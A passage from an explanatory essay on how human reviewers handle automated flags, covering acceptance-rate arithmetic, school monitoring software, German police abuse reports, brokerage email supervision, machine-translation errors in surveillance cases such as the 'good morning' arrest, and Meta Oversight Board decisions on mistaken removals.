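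Any company that has seen this happen has a strong reason to report more users. Some of those users will be novelists or teenagers in a dark mood, and a mistaken police visit to one of them is unlikely to harm the company nearly as much.

Some evidence points to the opposite incentive. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should make it safer for a reviewer not to act on a flag. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that a flag weakens this protection, because once a record shows that somebody looked at the conversations and the company chose not to call the police, its inaction looks like a decision.

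Accountability can make reviewers more careful. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use algorithms, cites research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and relied less on the machine. It also cites a laboratory study suggesting that people can shift blame more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person.

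A reviewer who is held accountable only for missed threats has little reason to look for evidence that a writer is innocent. *Computer Says No* suggests putting decision-makers in direct contact with the people their decisions affect. A school counsellor who confirms a flag will probably meet the pupil, but an intelligence analyst or a subcontracted moderator almost never meets the writer.

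## How often flags are accepted, and what an acceptance rate shows

An organisation can easily calculate its acceptance rate because the system records each reviewer's decision, whatever the reason for it, but the rate is harder to interpret. If reviewers confirm 90% of flags, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be confirming nearly every flag, right or wrong.

### How many false flags got through

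Suppose reviewers confirm 90 out of 100 flags, but a careful check by other people finds that only 60 were correct. Even if the reviewers confirmed all 60 correct flags, their other 30 confirmations were false flags, so they accepted at least three-quarters of the 40 false flags.

The general formula is:

A = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here A is the acceptance rate, p is precision, h is the share of correct flags that reviewers accept and f is the share of false flags that they accept. Solving for f gives (A − p × h) ÷ (1 − p). Reviewers can't accept more than all of the correct flags, so h is at most 1, and therefore:

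f ≥ (A − p) ÷ (1 − p)

With A at 90% and p at 60%, this gives the 75% above. The true share of false flags accepted is higher if reviewers also rejected some correct flags. If they rejected one correct flag in ten, the 90 flags they accepted out of every 100 would be 54 correct and 36 false, so they would have accepted 90% of the 40 false flags.

If the acceptance rate is below precision, the minimum is negative and therefore useless. If the acceptance rate is 100%, the minimum is 100% whatever the precision. For example, all 6,400 names on the lists of students that Homeland Security sent to the State Department in 2025 came back, including any that should not have been on them.

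The formula needs an estimate of p from people who judged the flagged messages without seeing the machine's verdict. If an organisation used its reviewers' own confirmations instead, p would equal A and the minimum would be zero, however careless the reviewers were. The independent sample can be small. If blind checkers found 120 of 200 randomly chosen flags correct, precision would probably lie between 53% and 67%. With an acceptance rate of 90%, the minimum share of false flags that reviewers accepted would then be between 70% and 79%. The checkers will make mistakes too, but they would have to make a lot of them to account for such a wide gap between precision and the acceptance rate.

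In the hypothetical system that scans 10 million messages a day, precision is 0.9%. The table compares two teams of reviewers that each confirm 95% of the 90 real threats. It assumes that every flagged message has a different writer.

| | Team that accepts 70% of false flags | Team that accepts 5% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats confirmed | about 86 | about 86 |
| Harmless messages confirmed | 7,000 | 500 |
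| People on the final list | about 7,086 | about 586 |
| Share of the list that is right | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 6% |

A manager who counted only missed threats would rate the teams equally. The second team is excellent by the standards of the experiments described earlier, but six out of seven people on its list are innocent.

When nearly all flags are false, the acceptance rate almost equals f, the share of false flags that reviewers accept. An organisation that knows it is looking for something very rare can therefore use its acceptance rate as an estimate of f and skip the exact calculation. If its reviewers confirm 70% of flags, they are accepting about 70% of the false ones.

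### School officials in Lawrence, Kansas

The closest school figures to an acceptance rate come from Lawrence, and the Associated Press obtained them through a public records request. Officials there dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts, so they accepted just over a third. If 30% of the alerts were correct, officials accepted at least about 7% of the false ones. If only 1% were correct, they accepted about a third of the false ones. The only judgements on record are the officials' own, so people outside the district can't tell from these figures which is closer to the truth, or whether any of the roughly 800 dismissed alerts came from a pupil in real trouble.

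School officials said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if Gaggle detected all of these within the ten months, most of the 400 or so accepted alerts must have been about something less urgent. Accepting a flag in a school may only mean that a counsellor talks privately with a pupil.

Lurye reports a false alarm that a school was able to check independently. Gaggle flagged pictures by students in a photography class for possible nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The pictures had automatically disappeared from the students' Google Drives, but some students had backups on their own devices and could show that the software was wrong. The check worked because officials could talk to the students, and it might well have failed if nobody had kept a copy. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false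 alerts.

Things had been worse soon after the rollout, when the superintendent and a school board member said that too little training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district had bought Gaggle in 2023 for $162,000 over three years. By October 2025 it had switched to another monitoring tool (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle*, 2025), so the best public figures on Gaggle are for a system the district no longer uses.

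Polk County's figures can't be compared directly with Lawrence's. Lawrence received more than twice as many Gaggle alerts in ten months as Polk County did in four years, although Polk County has more than 100,000 students. Polk County's 72 hospitalisations equal 14% of its alerts, but that percentage measures how officers responded, and some of the other alerts may have been correct and needed only a conversation.

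### Reports of child abuse material to the German police

American platforms send suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house, which forwards reports about German users to the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police. Many of these reports start with a flag from a platform's software. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC. Its staff found 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

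A paper from the Bundestag (2025), the German parliament, puts the number of criminally relevant reports in 2023 at 89,336 and describes this as just over half. It is slightly under half of the 180,287 total that Germany gave the European Commission. According to Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day by June 2026, and just over half were relevant.

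Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, calls the other 48% false reports and objects that they intrude on the privacy of minors. The intrusion is real, but "false" may be too harsh a judgment of the software. Platforms apply their own rules and American law, so a report can be correct by those standards without describing a crime in Germany. The 52% is best read as the share of reports that met the BKA's standard.

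The rate also depends on which stage is counted. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president as saying the agency passed on cases to state authorities 16,000 times out of the 205,000 reports, or about 8%. Much of the drop from 52% to 8% may come from multiple reports about the same person, a complication Sweden mentions in its own figures. Even a forwarded case can be wrong, as with the hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia.

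The BKA does not check everything it sends out with the same care. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the agency told a hosting company, Flokinet, that its servers held child abuse material and urged it to remove two links as quickly as possible. One link led to a film of the composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet's service had already been offline for six months.

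Flokinet pointed out the mistake within two hours. The BKA withdrew the request three days after sending it, by which time Meister had asked the press office whether anybody had checked the links. The press office said that in large investigations the BKA automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks providers to delete the content. It said links to legal content could be included by mistake in individual cases, but did not say how many. The BKA rejects almost half the reports that others send it, but apparently sent this request without checking the links.

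### Supervisors who cleared every email

American brokerage firms must monitor what their staff write to customers. *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026), a monthly list of penalties from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, includes a firm whose representative promoted private investments to customers and falsely described himself as an investment banker. Supervisors marked all of his flagged emails "compliant" without looking further or telling anyone senior. The firm acted only after a regulator's request led to an internal investigation, and then allowed him to resign.

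*Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, a summary of the settlement, reports that a representative sent more than a thousand misleading emails. The software flagged 130 of them, and supervisors cleared all 130. The firm paid $250,000 for this and for separate failures in monitoring trades.

FINRA considered all 130 of those emails misleading, so the count shows only how the supervisors treated correct flags, not false ones. They accepted none, so h is zero. The software also missed nearly nine in ten of the misleading emails, so even supervisors who accepted every correct flag would have been shown only a fraction of them, though one fraudulent email should have been enough to make them look for others.

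In an earlier case, Raymond James paid $2 million. According to InvestmentNews' *Finra fines Raymond James $2 million over emails*, FINRA found that the firm had flagged emails with a poorly designed word list and had assigned too few people to review them.

*FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a firm whose staff closed most of nearly 150,000 alerts about suspicious trades without investigating them, often in bulk and on the same day. At times the firm had only one employee reviewing them. At three minutes each, the alerts would have taken one person almost 7,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The firm later added staff, but reviews remained inadequate because nobody had written down what to look for. A new system then produced more than 15 million alerts, and staff closed nearly all of them without a meaningful review.

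A regulator chose to punish these cases, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. They are valuable because somebody rechecked the rejected flags, which hardly ever happens at a school or a platform.

### Why some reviewers reject most flags

| Reviewers | Flags they judged | Share they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Google, matches with known abuse images, 2023 | 1,576 | 98.9% |
| Yubo, suspected grooming, 2024 | number not given | 87% |
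| BKA, NCMEC reports, 2024 | 205,728 | 52% |
| Lawrence school officials, ten months | more than 1,200 | just over a third |
| Brokerage supervisors | 130, all correct | 0% |

Google's reviewers rejected only 18 flags, which is no reason for suspicion because hash-matching rarely makes mistakes. Yubo's figure is harder to judge because nobody has published an independent estimate of its software's precision. If 60% of its flags were correct, its moderators would have accepted at least two-thirds of the false ones. If 87% or more were correct, they might have accepted none of the false ones.

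Time explains part of the pattern. Lawrence's alerts came to about six per school day for the whole district, so officials could spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour. Platform moderators have far less time. One who reviewed reports for the dating app Bumble, some of them raised by software, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) that he had to check 100 an hour, or one every 36 seconds. But time can't explain all of it. The BKA's officers were already overwhelmed, according to its president, and they still rejected nearly half of the reports. A supervisor with 130 emails to read presumably had time to notice that a colleague was calling himself an investment banker.

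Acceptance also depends on what reviewers have the authority to decide. Officials in Lawrence could decide for themselves that an essay was harmless. Under Tennessee's reporting law, staff who recognised a joke might still have had to call the police. The BKA's staff have the most freedom, because they apply a different standard from the platform's. A platform's software checks for material that breaks the platform's rules, while the BKA's staff decide whether there is a crime under German law and a lead worth following, so they can't simply adopt the software's result.

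Officials in Lawrence also had the most context, because they could call a pupil in and ask. Bumble's moderator couldn't meet the users he was judging, although he could pass serious cases to a more senior team.

Reviewers may also prefer whichever answer ends the work, which would explain some of the same facts. For a school official that answer is "non-issue", and for a brokerage supervisor it is "compliant". For the Homeland Security official who received the spreadsheet of students, it was one instruction to terminate everyone. A high rejection rate can therefore come from careful reading or from a wish to clear the queue, and a reader can't tell which from the rate alone. The person flagged is still much better off with a lazy reviewer who rejects flags than with one who accepts them.

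### The figures that are missing

Lurye reports that companies selling school monitoring software do not disclose their false-alert rates, so the public learns them only if a school keeps its own records. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges* makes the same complaint about the frequency and accuracy of alerts, and cites the AP's finding that no independent research has confirmed the companies' claims to have saved lives.

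Platforms that scanned private messages in the EU had to report errors, but measured them in incompatible ways. Google and Yubo counted flags that their reviewers rejected. Meta divided the items and accounts it had restored by all the items it had acted on, which gave an error rate of 0.12% for 2024. Under that method, a wrong decision counts as correct if the person affected never appeals. Microsoft said it didn't have enough data to calculate a rate. The Commission had drawn up a standard form, but the companies said it arrived too late in the reporting period to use.

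Apart from Belgium, member states also did not tell the Commission how many reports were good enough to investigate. Belgium began to count only those reports in 2024, and its total fell from 11,910 to 4,284. A reader who missed the footnote would think that abuse reports had dropped by nearly two-thirds. Denmark came closest to a usable rate, with 2,097 cases opened in 2024 against 10,918 reports, or 19%, down from 33% in 2022. Denmark's lower rate could mean that more of the reports were wrong, that more of them concerned the same people, or that the police had too few officers to follow them up.

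The formula requires an acceptance rate and an independent measure of precision, and none of these sets of figures includes both.

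## Reviewing messages in a language the reviewer cannot read

Measuring precision independently requires people who can read the flagged messages. Many reviewers read only English or Hebrew, but the messages are in Arabic, Urdu or Persian. These reviewers work from a machine translation, and the colleagues who re-check their decisions may do the same.

Suppose an English-speaking reviewer opens a flag and reads "We will hurt them tomorrow." At least three different messages could have produced that text.

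| What the writer wrote | Where the mistake happened | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | Nowhere | "We will hurt them tomorrow" |
| A football fan's boast before a match | In the flagging | "We will hurt them tomorrow" |
| A greeting | In the translation | "We will hurt them tomorrow" |

The reviewer has a fair chance of clearing the football fan, because the thread will probably mention the match, but little chance of clearing the person who wrote the greeting. The English translation of the greeting is a threat, and she can't read the original to see that the translation is wrong. She also depends on the same translator for the rest of the thread.

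If the software scans the translation, a translation error alone can cause a flag. If it scans the original, a good translation can reveal a false flag. But when one language model both flags and translates the message, it may misread a word and get both wrong, and the reviewer will think the translation confirms the flag.

Even very rare translation errors can lead a reviewer to confirm many harmless messages as threats. Suppose the hypothetical system that scans 10 million messages a day translates them all first, and one harmless message in 100,000 is mistranslated as a threat. That makes about 100 such messages a day, as many as there are real threats. If the classifier flags 90% of both, the queue contains 90 real threats and 90 mistranslations, besides the 10,000 ordinary false flags. A reviewer with unlimited time who never misjudged an English sentence would reject all the ordinary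 false flags and confirm the other 180. Half of the people she identified as threats would be innocent, even if the machine's label were hidden from her.

### How harmless messages come out as threats

Small features of a language can change the meaning of a message completely.

| Source of error | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | In Palestinian Arabic, *biddi* means "I want" and *biddish* means "I don't want". In Arabic script they differ by one letter. | A refusal becomes a wish. |
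| Pronouns | Spanish *va a matarlo* can mean that he, she or you will kill him. | A warning about one person becomes an accusation against another. |
| Names | Jihad is an ordinary Arabic first name, and Arabic has no capital letters. | A friend's visit looks like holy war. |
| Religious phrases | Arabic speakers use *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr", for civilian victims as well as fighters. | Mourning looks like praise for an attack. |
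| Slang | In English, to "cancel" somebody means to withdraw support from them. | A literal translation sounds like a call to get rid of them. |

Idioms and satire are also difficult. In 2019 ProPublica asked language professors to run casual tweets through Google Translate. An Urdu speaker had written, in one professor's translation, that he had been spanked a lot and also gathered a lot of love from his parents. Google's version was "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." An officer who read that would at least know the translation was wrong.

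A satirical Persian tweet showed members of the Iranian elite raising their hands, with the question "Whose child lives in America?", mocking officials whose relatives live in the West. Google translated the question as "When will you taste America?", a dangerous error because it is grammatical and could pass for a threat. The "when" may have come from a Persian word that can mean either "who" or "when". Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, show an older translation program that prints both meanings of the word. Most translation programs pick one and don't indicate that there was another.

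### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook, smiling beside a bulldozer at work in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption meant roughly "good morning", but Facebook translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement over a “good morning” Facebook post. They took the bulldozer in the post as a sign that he was planning an attack, because attackers had used such vehicles before (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). They discovered the mistake only while interrogating him, and then released him.

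Arabic speakers discussed Facebook's translation error in the comments under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The caption was a single word, short for a colloquial phrase meaning "may God give them a good morning". One commenter thought the system had found a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning". Others suspected that it had confused the word with a similar one. The simplest suggestion is that it ignored one letter, without which the word can mean "hurt them". The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* reports that Facebook acknowledged its system's error, but none of the commenters could confirm which explanation was right.

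A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post beforehand. Police would neither confirm nor deny the details of that report, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The claim is plausible, since an Arabic speaker would probably have recognised the greeting at once. It is less clear how the post came to police attention, so the case may not have begun with a software flag.

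The officers considered context, and it made things worse. A man smiling over his morning coffee fits "good morning" much better than "attack them", but officers who had already read the translation noticed the bulldozer instead. This looks like anchoring, and giving reviewers more context may not correct a bad translation if they interpret the context to fit the translation.

### What officers and commanders read instead

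US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides whether refugees may enter the United States, advised some of its officers to work in much the same way. The International Refugee Assistance Project obtained an internal manual through a public records request, and ProPublica reported on it. The manual called free online services from Google, Yahoo and Bing "the most efficient approach" to translating refugees' social media posts, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. It is undated, but the request covered records created from 23 October 2017, the day after news of the "good morning" arrest broke.

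The agency accepted in its manual that online translation might "occasionally" fail on dialect or colloquial language, and left each officer to decide when to ask for an expert. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice pointed out that an officer who doesn't know the language is unlikely to know when a post needs one. The rule works when a translation is obviously odd, like the windy love in the Urdu tweet, but it fails when a wrong translation reads fluently, because the officer has no reason to ask.

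In a draft review of a pilot programme, the agency's own staff concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient" for understanding posts. In a separate review from June 2016, they found that two cases with possibly damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker and somebody who knew the region's culture, religion and terrorist groups.

The manual covered only refugees joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status. In 2017, 1,679 such refugees entered. The agency said it would not refuse anybody on the basis of social media alone, but it did not tell ProPublica whether officers still used the manual. ProPublica did not identify any refugee refused because of a mistranslation. Such cases would be hard to find because refugees usually receive little detail about why they were refused.

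Israeli commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepted Arabic without knowing the language, according to intelligence sources quoted in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Language models transcribe conversations in spoken Arabic and translate them into Hebrew. Commanders no longer have to get the material from the language centres of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and they can use it to choose people to arrest. (How the army justifies these arrests is a separate matter.)

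Going through a language centre presumably took longer, but if the sources are right, the change removed a person who knew Arabic and could have noticed a mistranslation before the intercepted conversation reached the commander.

Phone calls add another source of error because software must first transcribe them. If transcription gets 95% of sentences right and translation gets 95% of those right, only about 90% reach the commander intact. In an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described using Microsoft's cloud service to search such transcribed and translated material. The army can then cross-check the results against its own targeting systems. This can catch errors, but a targeting system that already contains the same mistranslation would appear to confirm it.

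The army didn't answer +972 Magazine's specific questions. It said that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the intelligence is as accurate as possible, but gave no figure for how often the translations are wrong.

### American analysts and Persian comments

Translation researchers distinguish between using a machine translation to get the gist of a text, passing it on to others, and conversing through it. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) explains that getting the gist doesn't require perfect quality, while passing a translation on demands more. A reviewer confirming a flag is deciding what the writer meant, and somebody may act on her decision, so she may need a better translation than gist reading requires, even if the task feels like getting the gist because she is reading quickly to see what a message is about.

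In the practice Martindale and Carpuat describe, US intelligence analysts who don't know a language use machine translation to pick out documents that look relevant, then send those to human translators. A bad machine translation can waste a translator's time or make an analyst miss a relevant document, but a human translator should catch the error before it reaches a report.

Martindale and Carpuat tested how well this works with 26 analysts at one of these agencies. The analysts had at least three months' experience of such work and knew little or no Persian. They read translated comments from Persian news sites about the war in Ukraine and about Hezbollah and ISIS. For each comment, they decided whether it was relevant, whom it was about, and whether its writer was for or against them. Two Persian language analysts read the original comments to determine the correct answers.

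The 12 analysts who saw a single modern translation identified whom a comment was about with nearly 80% accuracy, but judged the writer's attitude with only 70.5% accuracy. A reviewer of a possible threat needs to judge attitude, because a supporter of ISIS and someone mocking ISIS may use the same names.

Accuracy in judging attitude was 67.7% when the translation was poor and 72.5% when it was good. The gap is small, so translation quality explains only part of the difficulty. Short comments from strangers are hard to interpret in any language, and it isn't clear how well Persian speakers would have done under the same conditions. The researchers also chose threads with misleading translations, so everyday accuracy may be higher.

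Showing analysts a second translation from a different system helped them judge relevance. The researchers estimated that an analyst who was right 75% of the time with one translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. Systems trained on different data are less likely to make the same mistake, so a disagreement between them can alert the reviewer to a possible error. A second translation might have helped in the "good morning" case. One commenter on Language Log tried the worker's caption in Google Translate and got "Become them". That is also wrong, but it is so different from "attack them" that an officer might have asked somebody.

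The second translation did not reliably improve judgements of attitude. Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing two translations for sorting documents, but advise against reporting from machine translation unless an analyst who knows the language has verified it. By that standard, a reviewer should not confirm a translated threat until someone who can read the original has checked it.

### Whether readers notice a wrong translation

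In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people who knew no Spanish did badly on a task with translated Spanish messages. The researchers asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors saw her messages in Spanish with English translations, and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. Two of the four translations contained errors.

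One message, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas*, means "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages", and the correct picture showed a floor covered in writing. The translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a picture of a wall of sticky notes.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. Those with none did not rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones, even when it was as odd as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, which makes about 40 judgements per kind of error, so they may have noticed some errors without the test detecting it. Errors that changed the meaning led visitors with little or no Spanish to the wrong picture more often, but didn't make anybody less confident.

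Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on the translations mainly because they had no other way to decide. This is a different problem from automation bias, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not solve it, because a sceptical reviewer who can't read the original still has only the translation to go on.

People may not use the original text even when they can see it and it is in their own language. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 English speakers an English text beside a version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Some participants saw a simplified paraphrase, and others saw a version in which a researcher had restored much of the content missing from the paraphrase.

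People rated the more faithful version about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when the texts were simple stories, but they rated the two versions the same when the texts were difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius. In those passages, the paraphrase had a 14% overlap with the original's content words, compared with 45% for the faithful version.

ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases to be easy to read, so their losses of meaning are not typical translation errors. Participants gave only one overall rating, and some may have noticed the losses but preferred the easier text. Still, they had an advantage that a reviewer of Arabic messages lacks, and on the hard texts it made no difference to their ratings.

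Practice helps people who already know the language fairly well. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people judged English translations of spoken French. They could accept each sentence or spend points to have a professional translate it again, and they earned points if a program answered a question about the passage correctly. People with intermediate or fluent French got better at spotting which sentences to send back. Those with basic French didn't, and tended to send back more sentences to be safe. Incomplete or unnatural sentences were among the easiest errors to learn to spot.

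Some participants saw the likely errors highlighted. Their passages produced the most correct answers, 70% against 65% without help, but they earned the fewest points because they sent back almost anything highlighted. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance. For a flag reviewer it would be a safer mistake than accepting a bad translation, since it takes up a translator's time but doesn't put anyone's liberty at risk. However, the program that made the highlights could compare each translation with a correct English version, which no reviewer would have.

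### What back-translation catches and misses

A common way to check a translation is to have a machine translate it back. For example, a doctor who has her English instructions translated into Chinese can turn the Chinese back into English and compare the two English texts. If "drink fluids" comes back as something else, there may be a problem.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to decide whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. One group saw back-translations into English. The other saw a label from a program that estimates translation quality, such as "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source."

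Back-translation was much better than quality labels at exposing dangerous errors. When a sentence telling patients how to take two antibiotics was seriously mistranslated, 94% of the physicians who saw the back-translation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality label. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, 91% of the back-translation group and 37% of the label group made the right decision. The labels could be falsely reassuring, because the program rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the original.

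Physicians given back-translations did no better overall than they had with no help, on a score that combined accuracy and confidence, while those given labels improved. The labels were better for recognising good translations. A back-translation contains the errors of both translation passes, so it can make a good translation look wrong.

Back-translation can also hide an error, because the return pass may repair or repeat it. If a system translates "I'm going to kill him" word for word into a language where nobody says this as a joke, the result is a threat. Translating it back word for word gives "I'm going to kill him" again, so the two English texts match even though the translation lost the joke.

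Back-translation works for the person who wrote the original because she can read it, but most flag reviewers can't read the language. If a reviewer has an English translation of an Arabic message, translating it back gives her a second Arabic text she can't read. She could compare the letters, but correct translations often return with different words, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of an error.

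*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested whether 73 English speakers could judge if Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour. Each person had one of four kinds of help. The share of correct decisions was 65% with highlighted errors, 69% with a language model's explanation, 72% with back-translation and 77% with a table of questions answered from both the original and the back-translation. The researchers note that back-translation would not suit people who can read only the translation, and they leave a study of those people to future work.

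A reviewer could still be given a written explanation, but it may lead them to change a right decision to a wrong one. People who saw the language model's explanation did this in 13% of cases, almost twice the rate for those who saw a back-translation. Participants were also generally better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones.

### Better translations with fewer warning signs

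Machine translation has improved a lot since 2019, and a current system would probably handle most of the examples above correctly. Most of the experiments also used older systems. For instance, Martindale and Carpuat prepared their translations before large language models were available. The experimental results are therefore a poor guide to how often current systems make mistakes, but they still help show how people respond to the mistakes that remain.

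Newer translation systems may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to notice. Suppose an older system gets 10 messages in 100 seriously wrong, and six of the ten read so oddly that a reviewer would ask for help. She would miss the other four. If a newer system gets only three wrong, but all three read naturally, she would miss all three. Total errors would fall by 70%, but the errors she misses would fall by only 25%. The newer system is still better, but her requests for a human translator would drop from six to none, and the organisation may decide it doesn't need translators.

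People who can't read a language may also test a translation system in ways that reveal little about how well it translates the messages that matter. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes users of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu testing its new translation feature on unconventional texts, and warns that this could distort their view of it. A system may impress a reviewer by decoding a string of symbols and still mistranslate a greeting in dialect.

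Dialects are especially hard for language models because there is less text to learn from. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli intelligence officer, said in a 2024 lecture that when the army first explored language models after ChatGPT's release, existing ones could process only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. A source told +972 Magazine that there is too little spoken Arabic online for training. Unit 8200 therefore began training its own model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, reportedly 100 billion words of Arabic in all. Such a model could well make fewer mistakes with dialect. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the army was using it, and outsiders can't test it.

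An average quality score can hide errors of this kind. Suppose 90% of the messages are in a standard language and the translator gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10% are in dialect and it gets 20% of those wrong. It translates about 97% of all messages correctly, but more than two-thirds of its mistakes are in the dialect messages.

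## Content moderators who uphold mistaken automated removals

If Facebook removes a post by mistake, the user can appeal, and a second reviewer then normally judges the post again. This leaves her better off than refugees, who rarely learn why an officer refused them.

An author who loses the appeal can turn to the Oversight Board, a body of 21 human rights experts that Meta set up to rule on disputed decisions. Users in the European Union can also go to an independent dispute body. The Board takes very few cases, but Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts. Because the Board can ask Meta how each mistake happened, its decisions are the best public record of what goes wrong.

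### Two reviewers, the same mistake

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells that records stories and agreements. The belt was about the unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, British Columbia. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted a slogan that summed up the policy behind such schools. The artist explained all this and wrote that the post's only purpose was to raise awareness.

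According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, a classifier flagged an artist's post as possible hate speech, but with little confidence. A second classifier predicted that many people would see the post, so the system sent it to a reviewer, who removed it the same day. The artist appealed, and another reviewer also decided that it was hate speech. Nobody had reported the post, which had more than 4,000 views.

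The second reviewer can't have been copying the first, because Meta did not at the time tell reviewers that they were handling an appeal or what the previous reviewer had decided. It believed that knowing this would bias them, and the experiments on anchoring suggest that it had a point. But hiding the first decision only helps if the second reviewer is likely to reach a different one. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10 in 100 posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one of the 100 authors will have a post removed and then lose the appeal, but if the mistakes come from an instruction that all reviewers follow, as many as ten will.

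Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Board thought they might know little about the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America, though Meta said the post itself contained enough context. Their guidance was to err on the side of removal if a post contained hate speech and its author's intent was unclear.

Meta couldn't explain why the mistake happened twice, because its moderators did not record reasons for individual decisions. They also did not note when a post was acceptable because it condemned the hate speech it quoted, so Meta could not easily collect such posts and measure how often reviewers got them wrong. Without recorded reasons, a company can't tell whether a reviewer read the whole text and misjudged it, and so needs better guidance, or saw "Kill" and clicked without reading the rest, and so needs more time.

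The Oversight Board asked Meta to test whether reviewers decide more accurately when they know that the author has objected. Authors appeal only when a decision goes against them, so a reviewer who knows about the appeal also knows what the first reviewer decided, which may bias her towards the same decision. Only an experiment could show whether knowing about the objection improves accuracy more than any such bias reduces it.

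In two other cases, reviewers worked with less than they needed. In one, a user posted a series of images, and Meta's software flagged the second, which contained two slurs. According to the Oversight Board, a reviewer who could see only that image removed it, and Meta recorded a strike against the user. A second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta's policy experts did not review the post with access to the other images until the Board had taken up the case.

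In the other case, two reviewers wrongly removed a news outlet's report about the Taliban. Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer what a user intended, because this made their decisions less subjective and easier to apply at scale. It also said that unclear posts were removed by default. This approach removes much of the reason for asking a person, since software is worst at judging intent. Meta also had a system for reviewing some removals again, but this post's priority score was too low for the reviewing capacity that Meta had allocated to that market.

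### A cartoon in the wrong bank

Hash-matching rarely makes mistakes, but its results depend on the quality of its list of known files. Meta keeps its lists in Media Matching Service banks, one for each policy or part of a policy. A bank can delete matching images as people upload them, search old posts for them, or give guidance to reviewers looking at an image it contains.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images associated with criminal organisations. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered such a bank, but this safeguard did not keep the cartoon out.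 The software then correctly matched copies of the cartoon across the platform and removed them.

Of the 215 users who appealed the cartoon's removal, 210 won, so reviewers can evidently overrule the software on appeal. But each successful appeal restored only one post, and the image stayed in the bank.

Meta had an alert that went off when users kept winning appeals over the same image. It reached an engineering team around the time of the removals. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not taken the cartoon out of the bank. Far fewer than 210 successful appeals would have justified removing it. Even if reviewers wrongly restored one in ten images that broke the rules, such an image would win five appeals in a row by chance only once in 100,000 times.

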